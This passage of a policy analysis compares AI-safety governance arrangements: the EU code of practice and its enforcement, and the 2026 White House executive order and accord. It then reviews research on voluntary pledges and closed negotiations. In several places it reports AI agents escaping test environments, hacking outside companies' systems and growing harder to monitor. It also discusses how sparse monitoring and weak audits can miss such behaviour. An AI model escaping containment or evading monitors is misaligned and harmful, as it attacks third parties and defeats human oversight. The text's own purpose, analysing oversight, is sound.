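Unequal access does not prove unequal influence. If anyone kept detailed minutes, they are not public, so researchers cannot use them to check whether the downgrading of discrimination followed a developer's request. When the final code appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, lent some support to the critics' case by calling it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. "Stakeholders" could include civil society, but in her next sentence she invited model providers to sign.

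Closed meetings have also continued since the code was published. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. This gives companies a regular forum to discuss what its vaguer phrases mean.

### Who signed, and the complaint that the code exceeds the law

Signing is voluntary. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which the Commission says means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

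The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral had still not published a safety framework in July 2026. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to give such a framework to the AI Office, so Mistral may have one that outsiders haven't seen.

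Google signed the code but was concerned about departures from existing copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risk. It said that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach".

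Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Meta's complaint has some basis. The Act's article on the most advanced models requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not explicitly require outsiders to do it. The Act's preamble mentions independent external testing only "as appropriate". The code makes external testing a general rule, with exemptions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has since gone further and described the use of outside experts as an obligation under the Act itself.

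The Commission can reply that signing is voluntary, but that helps Meta only if the AI Office accepts other ways of complying with the Act. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies to sign the code or comply with its three chapters "another way". On that reading, the office uses the code to judge even a company that rejected it. Critics of the workshops and critics of the code's reach could both be right, since developers may have won exemptions in a text that still requires more than the Act does.

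On the five-level scale, the duties in the Act are level 5. The code by itself would be lower, because the state cannot fine a company merely for departing from it. But a signatory that departs from the code loses its easiest way to show that it obeys the law, a risk that signatories in Washington and Seoul did not face.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the AI Act.

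Until August, EU bodies could only ask for access, as Britain's institute still does, and Anthropic had no obligation to make its earlier offer to let the EU's cybersecurity agency use its Mythos model. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary".

The powers took effect days after the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three companies' systems during tests. Officials said both developers had told the Commission about these incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

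The AI Office took the first formal step within the month, when it sent its first requests for information. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably better, because his firm works for providers and he quotes the letters' title. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

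The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Virkkunen told reporters that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The two American developers had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If that is accurate, it clearly shows what a legal power adds, and Canada's ministers had no such power.

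On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The scientific panel, a group of independent scientists, had contributed questions. The questions also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

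By early December the Commission had announced no fines and had not ordered any developer to change or withdraw a model. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Virkkunen said in November that the Commission always requests information first and could then investigate. Four months is a short time for a regulator, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to impose them.

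The Act may not cover these incidents at all. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the AI Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on this. Even if the official is right, the AI Office could act after an unreleased model had escaped but might have no right to inspect the test environment beforehand. It would still depend on the companies' cooperation for that, as other governments do.

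The AI Office also has few people for the work. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff dealt with AI safety before the new powers took effect. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In November Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify those declarations. Virkkunen's account of the incidents supports their concern. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, even when the law requires reporting, and she said they were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

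## The White House, 2026: early access to models and the accord on super intelligence

The European Commission can order a developer to open its models to inspection, but in 2026 the Trump administration settled for voluntary arrangements on early access and outside checks. An executive order in June invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days early. In September six companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits, reportedly drafted by the head of one of them. On 3 December officials and the signatories added dates to the accord, and part of it became firmer than any purely voluntary text in the earlier cases.

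### From 90 days of early access to 30

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and contacts between American officials and developers followed. News came on 5 May that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its reviews cover cybersecurity, misuse and other threats to national security.

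The White House was also preparing an executive order, and a draft provided for 90 days of early access to models. On 21 May the White House cancelled a signing that company executives were due to attend. On 2 June Trump signed an order that offers up to 30 days of early access.

Under *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026, AGORA's unofficial copy), the director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while still developing the model. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", early users whom the company and the government choose together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

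Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public in November. Under the order, the government could get the model as early as 1 September. The developer could also comply by handing it over on 29 September, because the order sets a maximum period of early access but no minimum. If officials then found that the model could shut down a power grid, the order would give them no way to stop the release, because it rules out any mandatory licence or permit. The order would not cover a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking.

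The order is binding on federal agencies but voluntary for companies. A developer that agreed to take part would be making a level 3 promise.

The companies may have influenced the cut from 90 days to 30, but their motive and the timing are weak evidence, because officials had their own reasons for a shorter wait. A developer that finishes a major model every four months would spend three of them waiting if the government used a full 90 days, and only one under the order. The cancelled signing also fits the idea that companies pushed for the cut. But the order begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and one of its aims is to get strong models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which need them to find their own weak points. Dated company comments on the draft would be much better evidence of lobbying. One form of company influence is on record, because the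 order requires agencies to design the access framework "with AI developers".

The agencies had until 1 August to do so. In September a coalition was still asking the administration to publish the result. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework before it could write safeguards into law, and that a government review of frontier models required public oversight. The administration has a fair reason to keep the tests secret, since developers could train a model to pass tests they knew in advance. That reason does not apply to the procedure, such as how long a review lasts and who sees the findings.

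The order may also help explain why the White House moved to delay the British institute's access to new models that September. If the institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", the order already placed its access after the US government's.

### Who drafted the accord and who signed it

In the week before the September lunch, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping, and they talked about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then discussed with Jensen Huang of Nvidia what principles the big AI companies could all accept before they next met Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win them over. This account is from NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Semafor.

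The Semafor report, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), attributes the story of the dinner to one unnamed source. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) repeats the account from earlier reports, so it is not independent confirmation. Zuckerberg's public comments fit the story, since he described the text as something "that the whole industry could come to". The evidence of company influence is therefore better than for the June order, but it does not show what the other executives added or removed.

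Trump hosted the lunch in the East Room of the White House on 29 September. The lunch table had 34 places, including his own, according to The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump's AI luncheon reveals who has the President's ear*. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026), published that morning, named most of the 31 people who had accepted. The table below combines that list with the signatures.

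| Group | Signed | On the guest list but did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and cloud companies | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Jeff Bezos (Amazon), Satya Nadella (Microsoft) |
| Chip makers | Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Sanjay Mehrotra (Micron), Lisa Su (AMD), Hock Tan (Broadcom) |
| Software and security companies | None | Nikesh Arora (Palo Alto Networks), Brandon Daniels (Exiger), Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar (Palantir), Bill McDermott (ServiceNow) |
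| Investors | None | Brad Gerstner, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks |
| Government | Donald Trump | Vice President JD Vance, Mike Johnson and nine other officials |

Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company because Sam Altman was at its annual conference in San Francisco. None of the published names belongs to a trade union, a consumer group or a university.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* confirms that Nadella and Bezos attended without signing. Their companies had both accepted the White House commitments of 2023. The accord's wording does not explain why they did not sign, because it addresses every company "training and deploying frontier models", and both companies sell access to such models through their cloud services. Microsoft had also agreed in May to let the government examine its models early. Neither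 company is bound by the deadlines that the signatories accepted in December.

Musk and Huang sat on either side of Trump. Amodei, who had called for slower development, sat near the end of the table with no official beside him, according to 聯合新聞網's *誰最靠近川普 一張座位表看AI巨頭權力排序*, a Taiwanese article based on New York Times reporting. The seating plan is a poor guide to influence, though several newspapers treated it as one. Amodei had met Trump privately two days earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei And More*, which cites Axios. The executives had also received the draft before the meeting.

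The lunch lasted two hours and was closed to the press. Afterwards Trump took the executives out to the White House driveway and answered questions for about half an hour, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He called the accord "almost like a constitution". Earlier that day he had said his administration would not support calls for additional "guardrails", as Mint's *Why Trump's AI luncheon seating chart matters* reported.

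### Four layers of control

The document's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here refers to AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities.

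Most news reports describe the accord as one page long, while Mascellino counts two pages, including one of signatures, so both descriptions are consistent with a single page of text. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording at length, with xAI as the signatory from Musk's group. CBS News calls the company SpaceXAI, and in December the White House listed SpaceX. All three names refer to the same Musk business, so every version has six company signatories. However, the different names make it unclear whether the promise about boards of directors applies to the board of an AI developer or of a rocket company.

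The accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company. For example, if an AI agent breaks out of a test and reaches another company's server, the developer's *internal controls* should detect and stop it. An *internal team* makes sure the detection works and the company repairs whatever failed. An *external auditor* or evaluator then assesses the controls independently, perhaps by staging 20 escapes and counting how many the developer notices. If it notices only 14, the result goes to an *independent committee of the board*, which has to ensure that the company fixes the problem.

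The fourth layer addresses a weakness of internal teams, which can do little if managers are free to ignore them. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee of directors that hears from the team and the auditor gives such warnings a second route.

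The third layer is weaker than it sounds, because the auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer decides to monitor one in every hundred actions that its agents take. If the software does this reliably, the controls work as intended and the developer could pass, even though 99% of its agents' actions go unmonitored. An auditor could object that the accord requires "robust" controls, but the text does not define the word.

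The American accord provides a check on the company's safeguards but doesn't require outsiders to measure what the model can do. An auditor who knows that the safeguards work but not what the model can do can say little about the remaining danger. The European code of practice has almost the reverse problem, because it generally requires outsiders to test the model but not the safeguards.

The four layers also do not require a company to pause training or delay a release while it repairs a fault. In the example, the developer could launch the model on the day the auditor reported the six missed escapes.

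The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, and says models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That clause, which followed the break-ins by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a narrow, practical form of loss of control. The 2023 commitments did not address models that attack outsiders during testing. The accord's layers don't mention bias, deepfakes or jobs.

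They don't mention extinction either, although Anthropic warned investors that week, in a leaked share prospectus, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu noted. A prospectus protects a company from investors who might later complain they weren't warned, whereas the accord had to suit six signatories and a president who wanted the technology to grow quickly.

All four layers of the accord, as signed in September, are at level 3 because the external auditor provides a check but none of the promises had a date.

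### What the companies had asked for that month

Amodei and Altman had both pushed for government safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

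| Public request | Backed by | Closest provision in the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national rules | OpenAI | "It may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops |
| Evaluators embedded in each company | Anthropic, OpenAI | An external auditor or evaluator, who need not be embedded |
| A coordinated, slower pace | Amodei, with Altman's agreement | Regular meetings on safety standards and best practices |
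| Global cooperation | Amodei | None in the four layers |

The accord gives OpenAI and Anthropic less than they had requested on every item compared. An embedded evaluator who works at a company every day can notice in the first week of training that an agent is behaving strangely and ask the engineers why nobody stopped it, whereas an auditor who visits twice a year sees the records the company has kept.

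One explanation for the gap is that every signatory had to agree. Zuckerberg had implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and he reportedly wrote the draft. Trump opposed new restrictions. According to the Taiwanese article, people with knowledge of the matter described the accord as only a basic threshold for taking part in the discussion. Amodei may therefore have considered the text inadequate but signed it to keep his place in later talks. This is an inference, though he did stress to reporters that the accord was only "a start".

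Zuckerberg used the same words, telling reporters that "the idea isn't that this is the only thing that we will ever do", according to NDTV. The two men almost certainly meant different things, since only one of them wanted the industry to slow down. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as closer to settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Competition law is another possible reason the accord doesn't address the pace of development. Rivals that agree to limit or delay production risk breaking that law. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The law firm thinks even the promise to meet regularly on standards could raise such concerns. Companies can't remove this risk by signing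 an accord with a president, but Congress could remove it by exempting safety agreements from competition law or by setting the pace itself.

The accord did not cancel the stronger promises that Anthropic and OpenAI had made separately. It probably changes least for those two companies and most for signatories such as xAI, whose safety framework was weak, and Nvidia, whose main business is chips. xAI might hire a competent auditor because its rivals have agreed to do so, which Amodei's essay could not have brought about.

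### The task force and the December deadlines

At the lunch Trump promised to name someone within days to lead his AI policy, and he told reporters he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. On 4 October he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

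The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its main task, in Trump's words, is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, so it might hesitate to recommend anything that would slow a launch.

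On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. The White House statement, as CNA reported it, includes a date for every layer.

| Layer | What the companies agreed on 3 December | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | 4 |
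| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | 3 |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | 3 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | 3 |

The promise on internal controls now has a date, and the accord already provided for an outsider to assess the controls. The promise therefore reaches level 4, which none of the 2023 commitments, the Seoul pledge or OpenAI's promises to Canada had reached. The promises to form a team and hire an auditor have dates but no outside check on whether the companies keep them. The January date for the board committee is only a target, so a company whose committee meets in March could still say it had kept its promise.

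Even the level 4 grade is narrow, because the minimum standards are "internal" and the reported statement does not specify what they must contain or whether all six companies will use the same ones. A company could meet the deadline with a standard that only required it to keep a list of its running agents.

The deadlines are also in an odd order. Companies must hire an auditor within four weeks of the meeting, over Christmas, but the standards the auditor will check them against aren't due until a month later. Board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same day the standards are due. Unless a company moves faster than required, its directors will be reviewing controls that no independent party has had time to test. The committee's first meeting could still be useful if the directors agree on what the auditor should examine, but they can't learn much from it about whether the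 controls work.

CNA reported no date by which the auditor must deliver its first report or a company must publish it. Under the accord, the findings go to the board. Journalists could still check part of the promise on 1 January 2027 by asking each of the six companies who its auditor is, when they signed the contract, whether the auditor may examine models that are still in training, and what other work it does for the company. If a company refused to name its auditor, the public would have to trust that it had one.

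The meeting also produced a statement in which officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may be right, but the companies that made the discoveries joined in presenting it, and the reported statement includes no evidence for it.

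### Self-policing and its critics

Speed is the accord's clearest advantage. The companies signed it within about a week of the dinner where Zuckerberg reportedly began to think about it, whereas the White House took eleven weeks in 2023 to get from a first meeting to written commitments. Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which has similar provisions on risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. The accord also united companies whose leaders disagreed publicly about how dangerous the technology is and how fast it should advance. The administration met the signatories again after nine weeks to set deadlines, which Biden's officials did not include in the 2023 commitments.

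But parties can agree on a text quickly because it requires little of them. Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already had internal safety teams, so for them the second layer mostly describes existing practice. The external audit and the board committee are more likely to require something new. How much these layers add will depend on contracts and instructions that the companies write themselves.

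Critics focus on enforcement. The accord has no penalties, and Trump could describe it only as "morally binding". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks. Some breaches could still have legal consequences, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor could face a case, but it would be much safer legally if it admitted it had not hired one. Ferguson runs the FTC and helps to lead the task force, so he is in a good position to notice either a false claim or an admission.

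The complaint about auditors is more serious. NDTV Profit noted that the accord does not specify who chooses them or what standards they apply. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Six companies could therefore each hire a different auditor with a different method, and nobody could compare the results. An auditor that depends on one developer for most of its income would also have a reason to be lenient.

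Defenders could reply that companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. That works tolerably well because the law sets accounting standards, and auditors who ignore them can lose their licence or be sued. AI auditing has few such standards or penalties so far. California enacted laws in October that create a process to validate AI auditors, and Illinois now requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. If AI companies choose auditors who meet such state requirements, state law could provide some of the independence that the accord leaves to the companies' discretion.

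The absence of civil society is the easiest fault to establish. The lunch brought together officials, executives and investors, and CNA's account of the December meeting mentions only officials and the six signatories. No civil society group was there to ask why the four layers omit jobs and deepfakes, or why the audits should stay private. The task force will consult consumers and public interest groups, but its report is due a day after the last of the accord's deadlines, so these groups will probably have to give their views before they can know whether the companies met the deadlines.

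## How far the format explains the results

The table compares the eight cases. "Level" is the highest grade the main output reached on the five-level commitment scale, and "known delivery" covers what outsiders have been able to find out.

| Case and host | In the room | Absent | Secrecy | Risks | Drafting | Level | Follow-up | Known delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 (vice president) | 4 chief executives and 10 officials on 4 May | Critics, who had separate meetings | Readout, later a public text | Wide, but not extinction | Officials and companies, first draft unknown | 3 | Nobody named to check | Public evidence for 53% of indicators on average |
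| Downing Street, May 2023 (prime minister) | 3 chief executives and officials | Critics, independent scientists | Joint statement that left out the main promise | Disinformation to existential risk | Government and companies | 3 | A state testing institute | Early access to some models, with gaps |
| Senate forums, 2023 (four senators) | 15 to 22 guests per session | Varied by session | No press at first session, most written statements public | Wide, one subject per session | The four senators | 2 | Left to committees | One law on a roadmap subject, weakly linked |
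| Bletchley Park, 2023 (Britain) | About 150 over two days, fewer with the leaders | Unions; China at the testing session | Summaries published | Mostly frontier models | Governments, with Britain as chair | 2, but 3 for a scientific report | Later summits | Report published, uneven access to models |
| Seoul, 2024 (Britain and South Korea) | 16 companies signed, attendance unclear | DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign | Bargaining private, text public | Mostly catastrophic | Unclear | 3 | A deadline, but no official to read the results | 10 of 16 clearly published a framework |
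| Single harms, 2024–2026 (Munich conference, White House, Canadian ministers) | 20 companies signed at Munich, one company met Canada's ministers | Midjourney at Munich, other developers in Canada | Talks private, results public | One harm each | Companies at Munich, White House as broker, OpenAI and a minister in Canada | 3 | Progress reports for Munich, a second meeting in Canada | Patchy reports on elections, official access to OpenAI's protocols in Canada |
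| EU code, 2024–2026 (AI Office) | Nearly 1,000 participants | Critics at the developers' workshops | Drafts public, workshops private | Copyright, transparency and four large-scale risks | 13 independent experts | 5 for the law behind it | A regulator with powers since August 2026 | 21 full signatories, formal questions, no fines |
| White House, 2026 (president) | 34 places at the September lunch | Unions, consumer groups, universities | Lunch closed, text public | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Reportedly Mark Zuckerberg of Meta | 3, then 4 for one of four layers | Meeting on 3 December | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

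Format seems to influence how precise a promise is and whether anyone revisits it, but it has much less influence on how binding the promise is. A talk with three executives and a pledge by 16 companies both ended at level 3. Purely voluntary promises stayed at levels 2 and 3 until December 2026, when one part of the White House accord reached level 4. The only legal duties came from an EU law that was in force before the talks on the code began.

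Eight cases are too few to measure the effect of each of the seven features of format. Even if each feature had only two options, there would be 128 possible formats. The best alternative is to compare two cases that are mostly alike, although even good pairs differ in more than one way.

### Promises that ask for little

A promise can have a high level and be kept in full, yet change nothing if it lacks depth. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define depth as how far an agreement makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment and concluded that enforcement matters little. They compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by the number of wrong notes, since an orchestra that has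 cut its rehearsals can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music.

Suppose ten developers each test a new model for 20 days before release. If they sign a pledge to test for 21 days, all ten will probably keep it, which adds ten days of testing in total. If they pledge 60 days instead, perhaps four will keep it and six will carry on as before. Compliance is then 40% rather than 100%, but the pledge adds 160 days of testing.

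Deeper promises are also more tempting to break. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with 100% tariffs. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. A 5% cut holds if each country knows that cheating would suspend the deal for two periods. Even if cheating would end the deal forever, the countries cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the problem exists wherever each party gains by breaking a deal that the others keep.

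The Seoul pledge fits this description well. Developers can publish a safety framework with little sacrifice, and most of the original signatories did. Holding back a finished model loses revenue and gives rivals time to catch up, and several leading developers later weakened their promises to hold models back. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise usually blame broken agreements on unclear wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances. Unclear wording was a problem in the AI cases, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally mainly because of competition, which better wording would not have removed.

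The historical evidence for the argument comes mostly from arms control and trade. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, close to what both sides already planned. In trade, governments agreed to deeper cuts in barriers while making it much easier for the new World Trade Organization to authorise retaliation against violators.

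Some treaties count against the argument. The START agreement, for example, cut warheads by 40% without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that it may have been less deep than it looks, because the Soviet system that would have built more weapons no longer exists. That is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because they can give the same reply to any example of a deep agreement without enforcement. Nobody can observe what the parties would have done without a treaty, or what AI companies would have done without their pledges.

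### An unsanctioned pledge in the chemical industry

Researchers have come closer to observing this in the chemical industry, where American plants must report their toxic emissions. The industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and ruined the industry's reputation. Members had to accept six codes with more than 100 management practices. As with the Seoul pledge, each company set its own targets. Companies also assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and relied instead on help and embarrassment. The chief executive of a lagging company might have to face its poor progress in a closed meeting with other chief executives.

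*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members in one analysis, but the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant in another that allowed for lasting differences between firms. The data are therefore weak evidence that the programme did harm, and they don't show that it made members improve faster.

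Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Judged by that total alone, Responsible Care might have looked like a great success.

Such a study is difficult mainly because companies choose whether to join. If firms join because they struggle to cut pollution, the programme will look worse than it is. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this by using facts about a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey may push the whole company into the programme, but it doesn't directly change emissions at the company's plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, the study found no reduction in pollution relative to the number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9%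 higher than that of comparable non-members, more than the average plant's yearly improvement of 6%.

Self-regulation has worked better in the American nuclear power industry. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the industry's own institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents at power stations. The industry had fewer companies, they competed less, and a government regulator backed the institute. The institute twice passed its own assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and do not depend on it.

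Frontier AI has features of both industries. There are few leading developers, as in nuclear power, and an accident at one could bring new rules for all of them. But most of their promises have had no regulator to enforce them, and there is no public inventory of dangerous model behaviour like the one for chemical emissions. The chemical results therefore give reason to doubt that a pledge alone will change much, though they come from a different industry with well over 100 members.

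### Secrecy

All eight cases include closed talks, so none shows what the same people would have agreed in public. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, used a game-theoretic model to compare open and closed bargaining. He concluded that openness makes it easier to hold negotiators accountable but can also worsen the bargaining itself.

*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, a discussion paper, uses a model to explain why negotiators may bargain less aggressively in private. The people a negotiator represents don't know how skilled he is, so if they can watch, a poor negotiator bargains more aggressively to look like a good one. He has less reason to do this if they see only the final deal. A chief executive might likewise refuse to give a government access to an AI model while shareholders are watching, but agree to it in private.

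The opposing theory is that an audience makes people behave better, because they have to justify their positions in terms of the public interest. Naurin tested both theories on business lobbyists in Sweden and the EU. *Backstage behaviour?* (Naurin, 2007) compared settings with different degrees of transparency and found support for the theory that openness can hinder problem-solving. His book *Deliberation behind closed doors* draws on interviews with lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm and on formerly confidential lobbying letters. He concluded that people overrate the good effects of publicity, but that even in private, lobbyists must adapt to the norms of the place where they lobby. A developer that wants shorter safety tests would probably talk to a minister about patients waiting for new medicines rather than its own profits.

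Closed meetings can also hurt people who are left out of them. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could choose between public and private messages. When participants had to compete, they used private messages to seek favours from those in power and make back-room deals. When all messages had to be public, competition fell and the results were more equal. The experiment supports the critics' worry about the EU's separate workshops for developers, because the workshops gave some participants a private channel that others lacked. It does not show that developers used the workshops to get discrimination moved down the list of risks.

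The Downing Street talks provide some support for meeting in private. If Sunak had asked for the companies' model weights on television, he would have found it harder to drop the request when they refused, and the companies might have worried more about setting a public precedent. But officials dropped the request partly because they could run their tests without the weights, which would have been a good reason in public too.

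The best comparison between open and closed meetings is from September 2023, when US senators held a public hearing on AI law the day before Schumer's first closed forum. Some guests at later forums found the discussion freer than at a hearing, but this may be due more to the looser format than to the privacy. Congress was still debating rules for frontier developers three years later, so neither type of meeting led quickly to a law on their most dangerous models.

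At that first forum, every guest raised a hand in favour of regulation. Naurin's findings suggest that executives in a room full of senators would do so whatever they thought of any particular bill, and raising a hand did not commit them to anything.

### Size and attendance

Sunak's meeting in Downing Street and his session at Bletchley Park five months later are the best pair for isolating the effect of a meeting's size. He hosted both, both dealt with testing models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part in both. At Downing Street, the three companies promised early or priority access, while the Bletchley statement, which named ten companies, ten countries and the EU, set out a principle about the importance of testing.

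This suggests that a host can get a firmer promise from a smaller group, since each added participant can object to the wording. But the easiest step, getting the three leading companies to promise access, had already happened in June. By November, Sunak still had to bring in more companies and agree on a role for other governments. Those governments may have wanted soft wording as much as the companies did.

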